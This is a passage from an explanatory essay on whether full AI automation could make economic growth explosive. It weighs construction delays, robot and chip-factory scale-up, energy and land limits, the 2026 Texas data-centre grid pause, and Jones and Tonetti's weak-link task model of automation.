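Delay alone cannot stop growth in either version. If growth were zero, the economy would have been the same size T years ago, and it could have paid then for enough equipment to grow. Delay slows growth more when equipment wears out, but it still cannot stop growth as long as new equipment, once it arrives, outpaces wear. For example, if 20% of the equipment wears out each year, a fixed two-year delay reduces growth from 30% to 16%.

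Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delays of a few years would cut growth to about 60% of the original rate, and that one can safely ignore this because other parts of the calculation are far more uncertain. Ignoring the delays is reasonable if the question is whether growth would be fast. But in their main example, where growth is 30% before wear, a cut of this size leaves 19%, which is no longer explosive. A delay is also a minimum generation time in Ord's sense, so it rules out infinite output in finite time.

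The delay in the formula is only about half the time it takes to build a plant, because builders spend the money gradually, as *Part 1* points out. A two-year project therefore counts as a delay of about one year, which would reduce growth from 50% to about 35%. The chip industry's long lead times are compatible with fast growth if every supplier can expand.

### Robots in factories and on building sites

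Software already does much of chip design, but expanding the supply chain takes a lot of physical labour. People construct the buildings, install, adjust and repair the equipment, and make its thousands of parts. For compute to produce more compute without human labour, machines would have to do all of this and also build more machines like themselves.

Robots are still far from being able to do this work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and find that most of them can't do much useful work. Buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also make about 570,000 robotic arms a year for factories, but production has doubled only about every eight years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that these arms have long been stronger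 and more precise than people, but engineers had to program every movement in advance because the arms couldn't see or think. The newer systems he describes can learn to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is considerably easier than installing a lithography machine.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots lack intelligence rather than hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Surgeons also operate with them, which is good evidence that existing machines can do delicate work when something competent controls them. Binder argues that if AI could do every job a person can do from a computer, it could also control a robot. He says current systems are not close to that level.

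Even with the right software, robots would take time to manufacture. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers got the world's entire output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each.

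These limits are less severe than they sound. Reducers need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with up to 120,000 people in total to run them. Working around the clock, those ten million robots would put in as many hours as 44 million people, about a quarter of the American workforce. These estimates assume that people do the building, so production could grow faster once robots could help build robot factories.

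### The case for accelerating chip production

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe a loop in which chips run the AI that controls robots, and the robots build more chip factories and more robots. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the probability that this loop would accelerate, even without better software or chip designs, at very roughly 80%. Their figure for a loop of software research alone is 50%. They call their work a rough research note.

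Their argument depends on r, the number of times output doubles each time the total input so far doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so copying alone gives an r of one. If having more robots and chips also leads to better robots, r rises above one. It could fall below one if raw materials become harder to extract, but the researchers argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

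As in the AK model, copying alone would not make growth accelerate, so the 80% is mainly a judgement that automated industry would improve its own technology by more than enough to offset scarcer materials. This seems likely because even a small improvement would be enough, though it would make growth accelerate only slowly. The estimate also assumes that robots can build chip factories without human help, and is not a forecast that such robots will exist.

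*Part 1* estimates how fast the copying could go. It uses American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and figures for the equipment each industry uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. Assuming that computing and robots costing $30,000 each replace all workers, and that technology otherwise stays the same, it calculates von Neumann's growth rate, as in the example with compute and power, but for a whole economy.

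If this economy reinvested everything, it would grow by 56% a year and double in about 15 months. Running the existing equipment around the clock would raise growth to 79% and cut the doubling time to under 11 months. Robots make little difference because they pay for themselves quickly. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its price in six weeks. Even without round-the-clock operation, the economy would double in just over two years if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing. *Part 1* notes that Davidson and Hadshar's later work at Forethought also gives a doubling time of about a year.

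Today's economy could not grow at this rate from the start, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the quickest transition that keeps consumption at its present level. It measures progress by the output of power companies, which expand more slowly than the other industries most important for growth. With equipment running around the clock and no construction delays, this output doubles in 2.4 years. An average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years raises that to about four years, mainly because the first plants are also needed to build the next ones. If the economy reinvests half of its output and the delay is half a year, the second doubling takes 2.3 years. The calculation starts when machines can do every job, which may be years away.

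### Suppliers that are hard to copy

In the tables, every industry can double its output if it gets twice as much of everything it buys now. That assumption is fair for steel or concrete but questionable for lithography machines. A commenter on *Part 1* argued that the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year would be hard with current technology. The author replied that chip production accounts for only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the sector could make up for long lead times by expanding more. The author also acknowledged that one of the tables' larger categories could hide such a bottleneck.

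An input that costs little can still limit production if nothing can replace it. At $200 million each, the 85 standard EUV machines that ASML plans to ship in 2027 would cost $17 billion, just over 2% of what the four largest cloud companies are investing in 2026. Its customers could easily pay for twice as many, but ASML can't make that many yet. Chip makers could use older types of lithography machine, which Nikon and Canon also sell, and another commenter thought older kinds of chip would be much easier to produce in large numbers. Those chips do less work for the same electricity, so they would reduce the shortage but not end it.

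Skill is another obstacle, because owning the right equipment is not enough. Samsung and Intel also buy their machines from ASML, and Intel was the first to adopt the newest type, yet TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Customers' greater trust in TSMC may be part of the reason. Elon Musk is planning a chip project in Texas called Terafab. Wei has said that TSMC could share a fab with Terafab only if TSMC runs it, to keep control of production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Musk wants Terafab to run its own plants. He hopes to start volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits that the date is very uncertain.

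Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and can't easily write it down, so it is slow to pass on to new workers. AI could spread it faster, because once a system has learned to run a fab, anyone with enough chips can copy that system. Tacit skill might therefore delay the first automated fab by years but hardly delay the hundredth. The AI running the first fab would still have to learn from experienced engineers or from its own trial runs, and more computing would do little to shorten a production run that takes weeks.

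ASML's plan to expand by 30% a year reflects the decisions of a company that depends on human workers and can't be sure how long the AI boom will last, rather than a physical limit. Demand can change such decisions. Denain and Rivière note that the United States increased its production of synthetic rubber by a factor of 4.65 a year during the Second World War, although it still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing. But synthetic rubber is much simpler to make than ASML's machines. If ASML wanted to double its output every year, its suppliers would also have to keep up. The company says its suppliers, including Zeiss, which makes the optics, are not holding it back at present, but that is with output growing by 30% a year.

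## Energy, land and raw materials

A company like ASML can expand with enough time and money, but no amount of investment can increase the Earth's land area or the sunlight that falls on it. If the compute loop needs such a fixed input, it isn't closed, and the input limits growth much as the number of workers does in the Solow-Swan model.

### Growth with a fixed resource

Suppose that machines do all the work and that output depends on K, which is everything that investment can increase, and R, a natural resource in fixed supply:

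Y = K^a R^(1−a)

As before, s is the saving rate and δ the rate of wear. Dividing the change in capital, sY − δK, by K gives

growth rate of K = s (R/K)^(1−a) − δ

As capital accumulates, each machine has less of the resource to work with, so R/K falls and growth slows. Capital therefore has diminishing returns even when machines replace workers. Growth ends when saving is just enough to offset wear. How soon that happens depends on 1 − a, the resource's weight in production. The table shows an economy whose capital initially grows by 30% a year, before subtracting 5% for wear.

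| Weight of the fixed resource | Growth once capital is 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger | Growth ends when capital is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 14% | 10% | 60 million |
| 20% | 14% | 7% | 3% | 7,800 |
| One third | 9% | 1% | – | 216 |

Technology can prevent the slowdown by getting more use out of each unit of the resource. If we replace R with ER, where E measures the use per unit, E has the same effect as technology in the Solow-Swan model. With a fixed supply of the resource, output eventually grows at the same rate as E. To keep growing by 30% a year on a fixed supply of energy, an economy would have to get 30% more use out of each unit every year. If the supply also grows, output eventually grows at the sum of the two rates.

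Progress can be slower if it makes everything more productive, as in Trammell and Korinek's example with land. The required rate is then 30% times the resource's weight, which is 3% a year for a weight of 10% and 10% a year for a weight of one third. Nordhaus estimates that American productivity has grown by 1% a year since 2000.

The formula assumes that more machines can always make up for less of the resource, which is doubtful for energy. Melting a tonne of steel takes a minimum amount of heat, and adding a second furnace doesn't reduce it. If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy, growth continues at full speed until the economy uses all the energy it can get, as in the earlier example with the technicians. Growth then drops to the rate at which technology saves energy. How long the fast growth lasts therefore depends on how far away the energy limit is.

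### How much energy the Earth can supply

Erdil and Besiroglu compare 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reaching the Earth with human energy use of about 4 × 10^13 watts, and conclude that energy use could grow a thousandfold. Their figure for sunlight seems too low and their figure for energy use too high. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, roughly four times as much. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the energy that users worldwide consume in a year. That works out to 1.4 × 10^13 watts, and losses in power stations and refineries bring the total to perhaps 2 × 10^13. Sunlight is therefore about 8,500 times human energy use.

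Solar panels could turn only a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth into electricity. Averaged over day and night, about 180 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground, and a panel converts roughly a fifth of that. Erdil and Besiroglu put the Earth's habitable land at 100 million square kilometres. Panels covering a tenth of that land would supply about 18 times present energy use. The next table assumes that output and energy use grow together.

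| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of habitable land | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Panels on all habitable land | 180 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 1,000 | 10 | 26 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,500 | 13 | 34 |

The last limit is more than 400 times as high as the first but postpones the end of growth by only 23 years. Putting panels on deserts and oceans too would add a few doublings at most.

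Nuclear power doesn't depend on sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This waste heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible. A hundredfold increase in energy use would raise it to about 4 watts, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by around 3°C. If energy use grew 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. Solar power adds less heat, because most of the light would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand does.

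Land leaves about as much room for growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, built-up areas cover about 1.5 million square kilometres and could expand 67-fold before filling all habitable land, a figure they round to 100. Expanding that far would leave no space for farms, forests or solar panels, but factories and data centres can have many floors, and output per square kilometre is far higher in a city than on a farm.

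Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold without any gains in efficiency, and that growth could therefore be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold increase over 20 years averages 26% a year, so growth would reach 30% only if it were faster in some years than in others. Still, the limits seem distant enough to allow a decade or more of explosive growth.

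These limits leave less time for accelerating growth. In the example based on Ord's formula, growth starts at 30% and keeps rising, and output is a hundred times larger after little more than eight years. By then it would be growing at about 120% a year and would have to slow abruptly unless energy were used more efficiently. Expanding into space would raise the limits but not remove them. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that if empty space became scarce, the speed of light would limit how fast anyone could reach more of it. The volume within reach would then grow with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

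### Waiting for a connection

Data centres have to wait for electricity in 2026, but none of these limits explains why. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. That was 1.7% of the world's electricity, which IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50%.

AI computing capacity has been growing much faster than that, 3.3-fold a year, so each unit of electricity now supports about 2.2 times as much computing as a year earlier. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen even faster, by at least 90% a year. Total energy use is still rising because more people use AI and because tasks such as generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

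The IEA's latest projection, from November 2026, is that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is slightly above the 950 TWh the agency projected earlier in the year and implies growth of 16% a year. The projection already accounts for shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency puts capacity at 120 gigawatts (GW) today and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade.

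Delivering that much electricity to data centres is harder than generating it. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA forecasts that renewable generation will rise by about 1,000 TWh every year, so a single year's increase would be enough for all the data centres expected in 2030. But a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Transformers that manufacturers used to deliver within 6 to 12 months now take two to four years, and the largest take up to five.

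Many developers in the United States plan to burn gas instead. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA had counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to American data centres by August 2026, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union. Many of these plants will probably never be built. The IEA estimated earlier in 2026 that on-site gas would power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030, and found that developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the American on-site projects. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders jumped by 70% in 2025. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, partly because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. New reactors will take longer than gas plants. Google's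 contract for 500 MW of small reactors, for example, runs to 2035.

Like factory lead times, a long wait for power slows growth but can't end it. If all new equipment had to wait five years for a power connection, growth would fall from 50% to 19% a year, by the delay formula in the previous section. In practice it should fall less, since utilities can order transformers before anyone needs them and much equipment uses little power.

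The electricity supply matters much more if the whole economy grows quickly. With no gains in efficiency, 30% growth would require an additional 8,600 TWh in the first year, more than eight times the yearly increase in renewable generation. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by 3.8% in 2027. If supply grew at that rate, an economy growing by 30% a year would have to raise its output per kilowatt-hour by 25% every year. Data centres can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while because they use such a small share of it. But if their consumption rose by 50% a year, within ten years they would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025.

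### The pause in Texas

By August 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 474 GW to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of these projects. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, halted its first group study of large power users and its approvals for data centres of 75 MW or more. BNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In September, Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres.

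The state resumed those permits in mid-November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. By then Abbott had lost re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during the campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The audit was still unfinished in early December, and regulators were due to discuss it on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

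Companies will build far less than they have requested. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 302 GW from its first group study and put only 66 GW in the top tier. Even that is almost three quarters of the record peak demand. The pause had large gaps. According to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026), it did not apply to data centres that ERCOT had already approved and that were under construction, to those that generate their own power, or to parts of Texas on other grids. The exemption for data centres that generate their own power gave developers another reason to buy gas turbines.

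### Water, copper and critical minerals

Water shortages are mostly local. Data centres use water for cooling, which worries people in drought-prone Texas, where officials have struggled to find out how much the projects consume. A developer can build somewhere wetter or choose a cooling system that uses less water but usually more electricity.

Copper is harder to avoid because every transformer, cable and motor contains it, and Panorama reports that it is in short supply. Some other minerals may be plentiful in the ground but unavailable to particular buyers because of who controls the supply. The IEA warns that certain parts for power equipment depend on materials from a handful of producers, notably in China, and that trade restrictions have already targeted some of these minerals.

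Economists usually answer worries about scarcity by pointing to prices. If copper becomes expensive, mining companies open new mines and power companies switch to aluminium cables. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill rely on the record of such responses when they argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcer materials. It is a good argument, but the record comes from a world economy that grew by a few percent a year, which gave people decades to find substitutes.

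Recycling meets a smaller share of demand for materials when production grows faster. Suppose that equipment lasts ten years and that recyclers recover all its copper. If production grows by 3% a year, old equipment provides 74% of the copper for new equipment. At 30% growth it provides only 7%, because so little equipment was made ten years earlier, and mines have to supply the rest. Some mineral shortages may also increase demand for power, because smelting aluminium to replace copper and extracting copper from poorer ore both take a great deal of electricity.

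### How likely resources are to prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu think a fixed input is unlikely to block explosive growth. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, since the first farming societies. In that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. Using a statistical rule for estimating the chance of rare events, they estimate a probability of 1/(1.5 + 1), or 40%, that another bottleneck will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold.

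An estimate based on a single event is unreliable. Using Kremer's population figures, in which the growth rate rises about 450-fold, would lower it to 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves think the true probability is well below 40%, because land and energy leave so much room for growth and because a rapid increase in AI workers could make growth explosive for a time even if resources later ran short. They concede that the acceleration might be brief and end before growth reaches 30%.

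They also consider whether physical capital can expand fast enough. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for a sustained period and by about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth of about 30% a year would be only twice China's peak rate. But China was catching up, so it could copy methods that other countries had already developed. It could also import machinery, fuel and ore from a much larger world economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

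Their estimates of land and sunlight also reveal little about how soon anyone could put these resources to use. If the power supply grows by 4% a year and energy efficiency improves slowly, output cannot grow by 30% a year, however much sunlight is available. Slow growth in the power supply seems a stronger objection than any physical limit, at least for the first years of a boom. The objection is weaker for an economy in which robots could build the power lines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimated that power output in such an economy would first double in about four years, which means growth of 19% a year. At that rate, total output could grow by 30% a year if energy efficiency improved by 9% a year. The energy efficiency of computing has improved much faster than that, but steelmaking and construction would have to improve as well.

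## Tasks that still need people

Robots that could build power lines would ease the energy limits, but nearly all the estimates of explosive growth so far also assume that machines can do everything else people do at work. If some essential work always needs people, that work limits growth much as land does.

### Why slow sectors take over

The economist William Baumol described the basic problem, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A haircut takes about as long as it did two generations ago, while a shoe factory makes many times more shoes per worker. Barbers' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or nobody would become a barber, so haircuts get steadily more expensive compared with shoes. If people still want such services, a growing share of workers and spending goes to them.

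Suppose 100 workers make two products, which people always buy in equal amounts. Productivity grows by 5% a year for one product and not at all for the other, and at first each needs half the workers. Output grows by 2.4% in the first year. After fifty years, only eight workers still make the improving product, and growth has fallen to 0.4% a year. Output can never exceed twice its starting level, however productive those eight become.

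In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this idea to the tasks that make up an economy's work. Output depends on the amount X of each task:

Y = (average of X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A machine can completely replace a person within a single task, but if σ is below one, more of one task is a poor substitute for another. The exponent inside the brackets is then negative, so a very abundant task adds almost nothing to the average, and the scarce tasks, or weak links, largely determine the result. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the economy does 1 unit of each of half its tasks and a million units of each of the rest, output is just under 2.

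Weak links can also raise the pay of the people who work on them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and the rest becomes more valuable when software reads scans cheaply.

### What unlimited automation of some tasks would add

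Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks contributes its share of costs to the average in the formula, so we can write the average at the start as s + (1 − s) = 1. Infinite output makes the first part vanish, because the exponent is negative. The average drops to 1 − s, and output is larger than before by a factor of

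(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. At the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. The paper also considers all work that people could do remotely from a computer, which it assumes accounts for half of labour's income and therefore a third of GDP. Automating that work without limit would raise GDP by 19% (the paper gives 18%). An earlier draft, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, used a σ of 0.5 for the same case and got 50%. Spread over a decade, a 50% gain would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

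The formula keeps the amount of all other work unchanged, as though programmers and accountants did nothing after machines had replaced them. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). That makes a large difference:

| Tasks with unlimited automation | σ | Gain if nobody moves to other tasks | Gain if everyone moves |
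|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software, 2% of costs | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Remote work, a third of costs | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Remote work, a third of costs | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Remote work, a third of costs | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The actual gain should lie between the last two columns. It should be closer to the last one if people have many years to retrain, because even if a lawyer never becomes a good electrician, her children may train as electricians.

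More modest automation adds less. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece, calculates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, would raise total output by only 20%. Even that is too high if tasks are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, output would rise by 8% at first and by 12% after people had moved to other work.

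Losing productivity in a task can lower output much more than an equal gain raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two newer figures from Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them ten times less productive lowers it by 68% "on impact", meaning after a sudden failure and before anyone can respond. The 68% figure fits an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2. If workers and equipment could move to the damaged tasks, the loss would shrink to about 6%.

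### Steady automation and steady growth

The task model can also explain how automation could continue for a century without growth speeding up. Let n be the share of tasks that still need people, and suppose that machines do all the others in unlimited amounts. The L workers divide themselves among the remaining tasks, so each task gets L/n of them, and output is

Y = L / n^(1/(1−σ))

If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, output per person grows at the rate x/(1 − σ). The same formula holds with a limited number of machines as long as capital's share of income is stable. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that this share can stay stable because new automation raises it while improvements in existing machines lower it.

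Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that gives growth of 2.4% a year, close to the long-run US rate. Growth accelerates only if the pace of automation rises. For output to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, about ten times the past rate.

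### Seventy years of American automation

Jones and Tonetti get this estimate from a study of how much past growth came from automation. They separate three sources of productivity growth: machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else, such as higher quality. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm does it when the machine has become as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

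In the private business sector, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. By the rule above, automation accounts for 2.4 points, which leaves about −0.1 for people's own improvement and all other sources together. Jones and Tonetti treat this as an upper limit. They assume that firms first automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, because work that is hard for people, such as arithmetic, is often easy for machines.

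People's productivity at the tasks they perform has hardly improved, after subtracting the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates are much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. Machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Stopping in 1987 would have eliminated half of the growth since then in retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing.

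Official statistics do not record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used a chatbot, OpenAI's Deep Research, to estimate this. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The average estimate for private business rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this use of a chatbot "heroic", and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

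The results depend heavily on those answers. In one check, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation was half as fast as the chatbot estimated. The gap between machines and people then falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and automation would have contributed almost nothing, since people and other sources together account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of productivity growth. Changing σ matters less. The gap is still 2.2 points at a σ of 0.1 and grows to 6.2 at 0.5.

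The estimates have also changed between drafts. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced an abstract that put the gap at 5 points or more. In the same month, Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, which summarizes a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reported that automation accounted for around half of past growth. Figures that change this much in two months are not a firm basis for fifty-year projections, although it is hard to doubt that machines have improved faster than people.

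### Two simulations of the future

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the task model. A fixed share of output pays for it, and ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. New ideas make people and machines more productive, but help machines much more. As machines improve, firms and laboratories use them for more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

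In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

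The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. It therefore describes an economy where all machines have already been improving as fast as computers have. Even so, growth takes decades to explode, because people still have to do the tasks that are automated last.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It plays the same part as the sum γ + λ/β in the model of automated research. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it,

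Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × capital's share / labour's share)

The two θs are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. For private business, θ is 0.5 for people and 4.13 for machines, capital's share settles at about 36%, and λ/β is one third. This makes Φ 0.95, just below the threshold of one above which growth accelerates without limit. With the computer industry's θ_K of 9.96 instead, Φ is 2.06.

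A Φ of 0.95 is so close to one that small changes would reverse the long-run result. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would push Φ above one, and published estimates of β vary by much more. When Φ is just below one, the long-run growth rate is the population growth rate times Φ/(1 − Φ). With population growing by 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, although getting there would take centuries. With a constant population, growth would slowly fall to zero. The slow simulation is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about the long-run outcome.

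Later versions give somewhat faster growth. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13% a year. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, this happens in 2040, and that draft uses a σ of 0.2. A lower σ alone should slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too. Jones and Tonetti published a new version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026. Its title still includes the claim that weak links "tame the growth explosion".

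In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) expects an outcome between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration over the next 25 to 30 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if machines eventually take over almost all the weak links. According to the translation, he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which first approached him after he had finished the article.

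### If a few tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with different assumptions about the last tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and the machines keep getting better, so growth explodes. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the pace at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. They give looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as examples of work likely to need people for several decades. In the slow simulation, the different assumptions lead to almost the same growth for the next 75 years, so past growth is little help in choosing between them.

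Jones and Tonetti calculate that if 5% of tasks always need people, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6. This again assumes that the amount of work on the remaining tasks doesn't change. In their simulations workers do move, and people start out doing 19% of tasks. Moving everyone to the last 5% would multiply output by 6.7. Unlimited machine output on all other tasks would raise output by another quarter, to about 8.5 times its starting level. The table repeats this calculation for other shares, with σ at 0.3.

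| Tasks that always need people | Output rises by a factor of | Years of growth at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 1% | 85 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 29 |

A small group of human tasks would therefore allow only a short burst of explosive growth. With 5% of tasks left, the burst would end before the economy had covered a tenth of the habitable land with solar panels. With 1% left, energy might become scarce first. This fits Jones's view that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The calculation assumes that anyone can learn the remaining jobs, which is optimistic, since eight billion people could not all become good electricians or kindergarten teachers.

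### Could automation become much faster?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links slow growth, but they disagree about how long the links will last. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist could have built Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago, and that it therefore leaves out what is new about AI.

One of his objections is that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. But companies have always had those reasons, so the historical pace of automation already includes the effect of such research. Coey's suggestion that AI might change the research process itself is harder to answer. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier results, ideas could become easier to find. Because Φ is close to one, even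 a modest improvement would have a large effect.

He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. In the task model, these are machines that can do many tasks, so they change the result only by speeding up automation. They could speed it up a lot, because an AI system that could do any job at a computer would take over thousands of tasks within a few years, while earlier machines took over one or two at a time. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks within ten years, x would average 7%, and output per person would grow by about 10% a year for that decade.

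Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly conclude from their work on automated research that fast enough automation can offset weak links. The weak links remain, but people move from one to the next quickly enough that output keeps growing, until they reach tasks that machines cannot do.

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its main assumption is that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blog bases the 2030 date on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and on the claim that the same progress will carry over to physical work. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of recent AI.

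The point about the data is fair. The claim about robots is much weaker, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, and most of the humanoid robots built in 2025 could do little useful work. Self-driving cars are a warning against quick extrapolation. As Jones notes, more than twenty years have passed since they completed a 2005 desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA.

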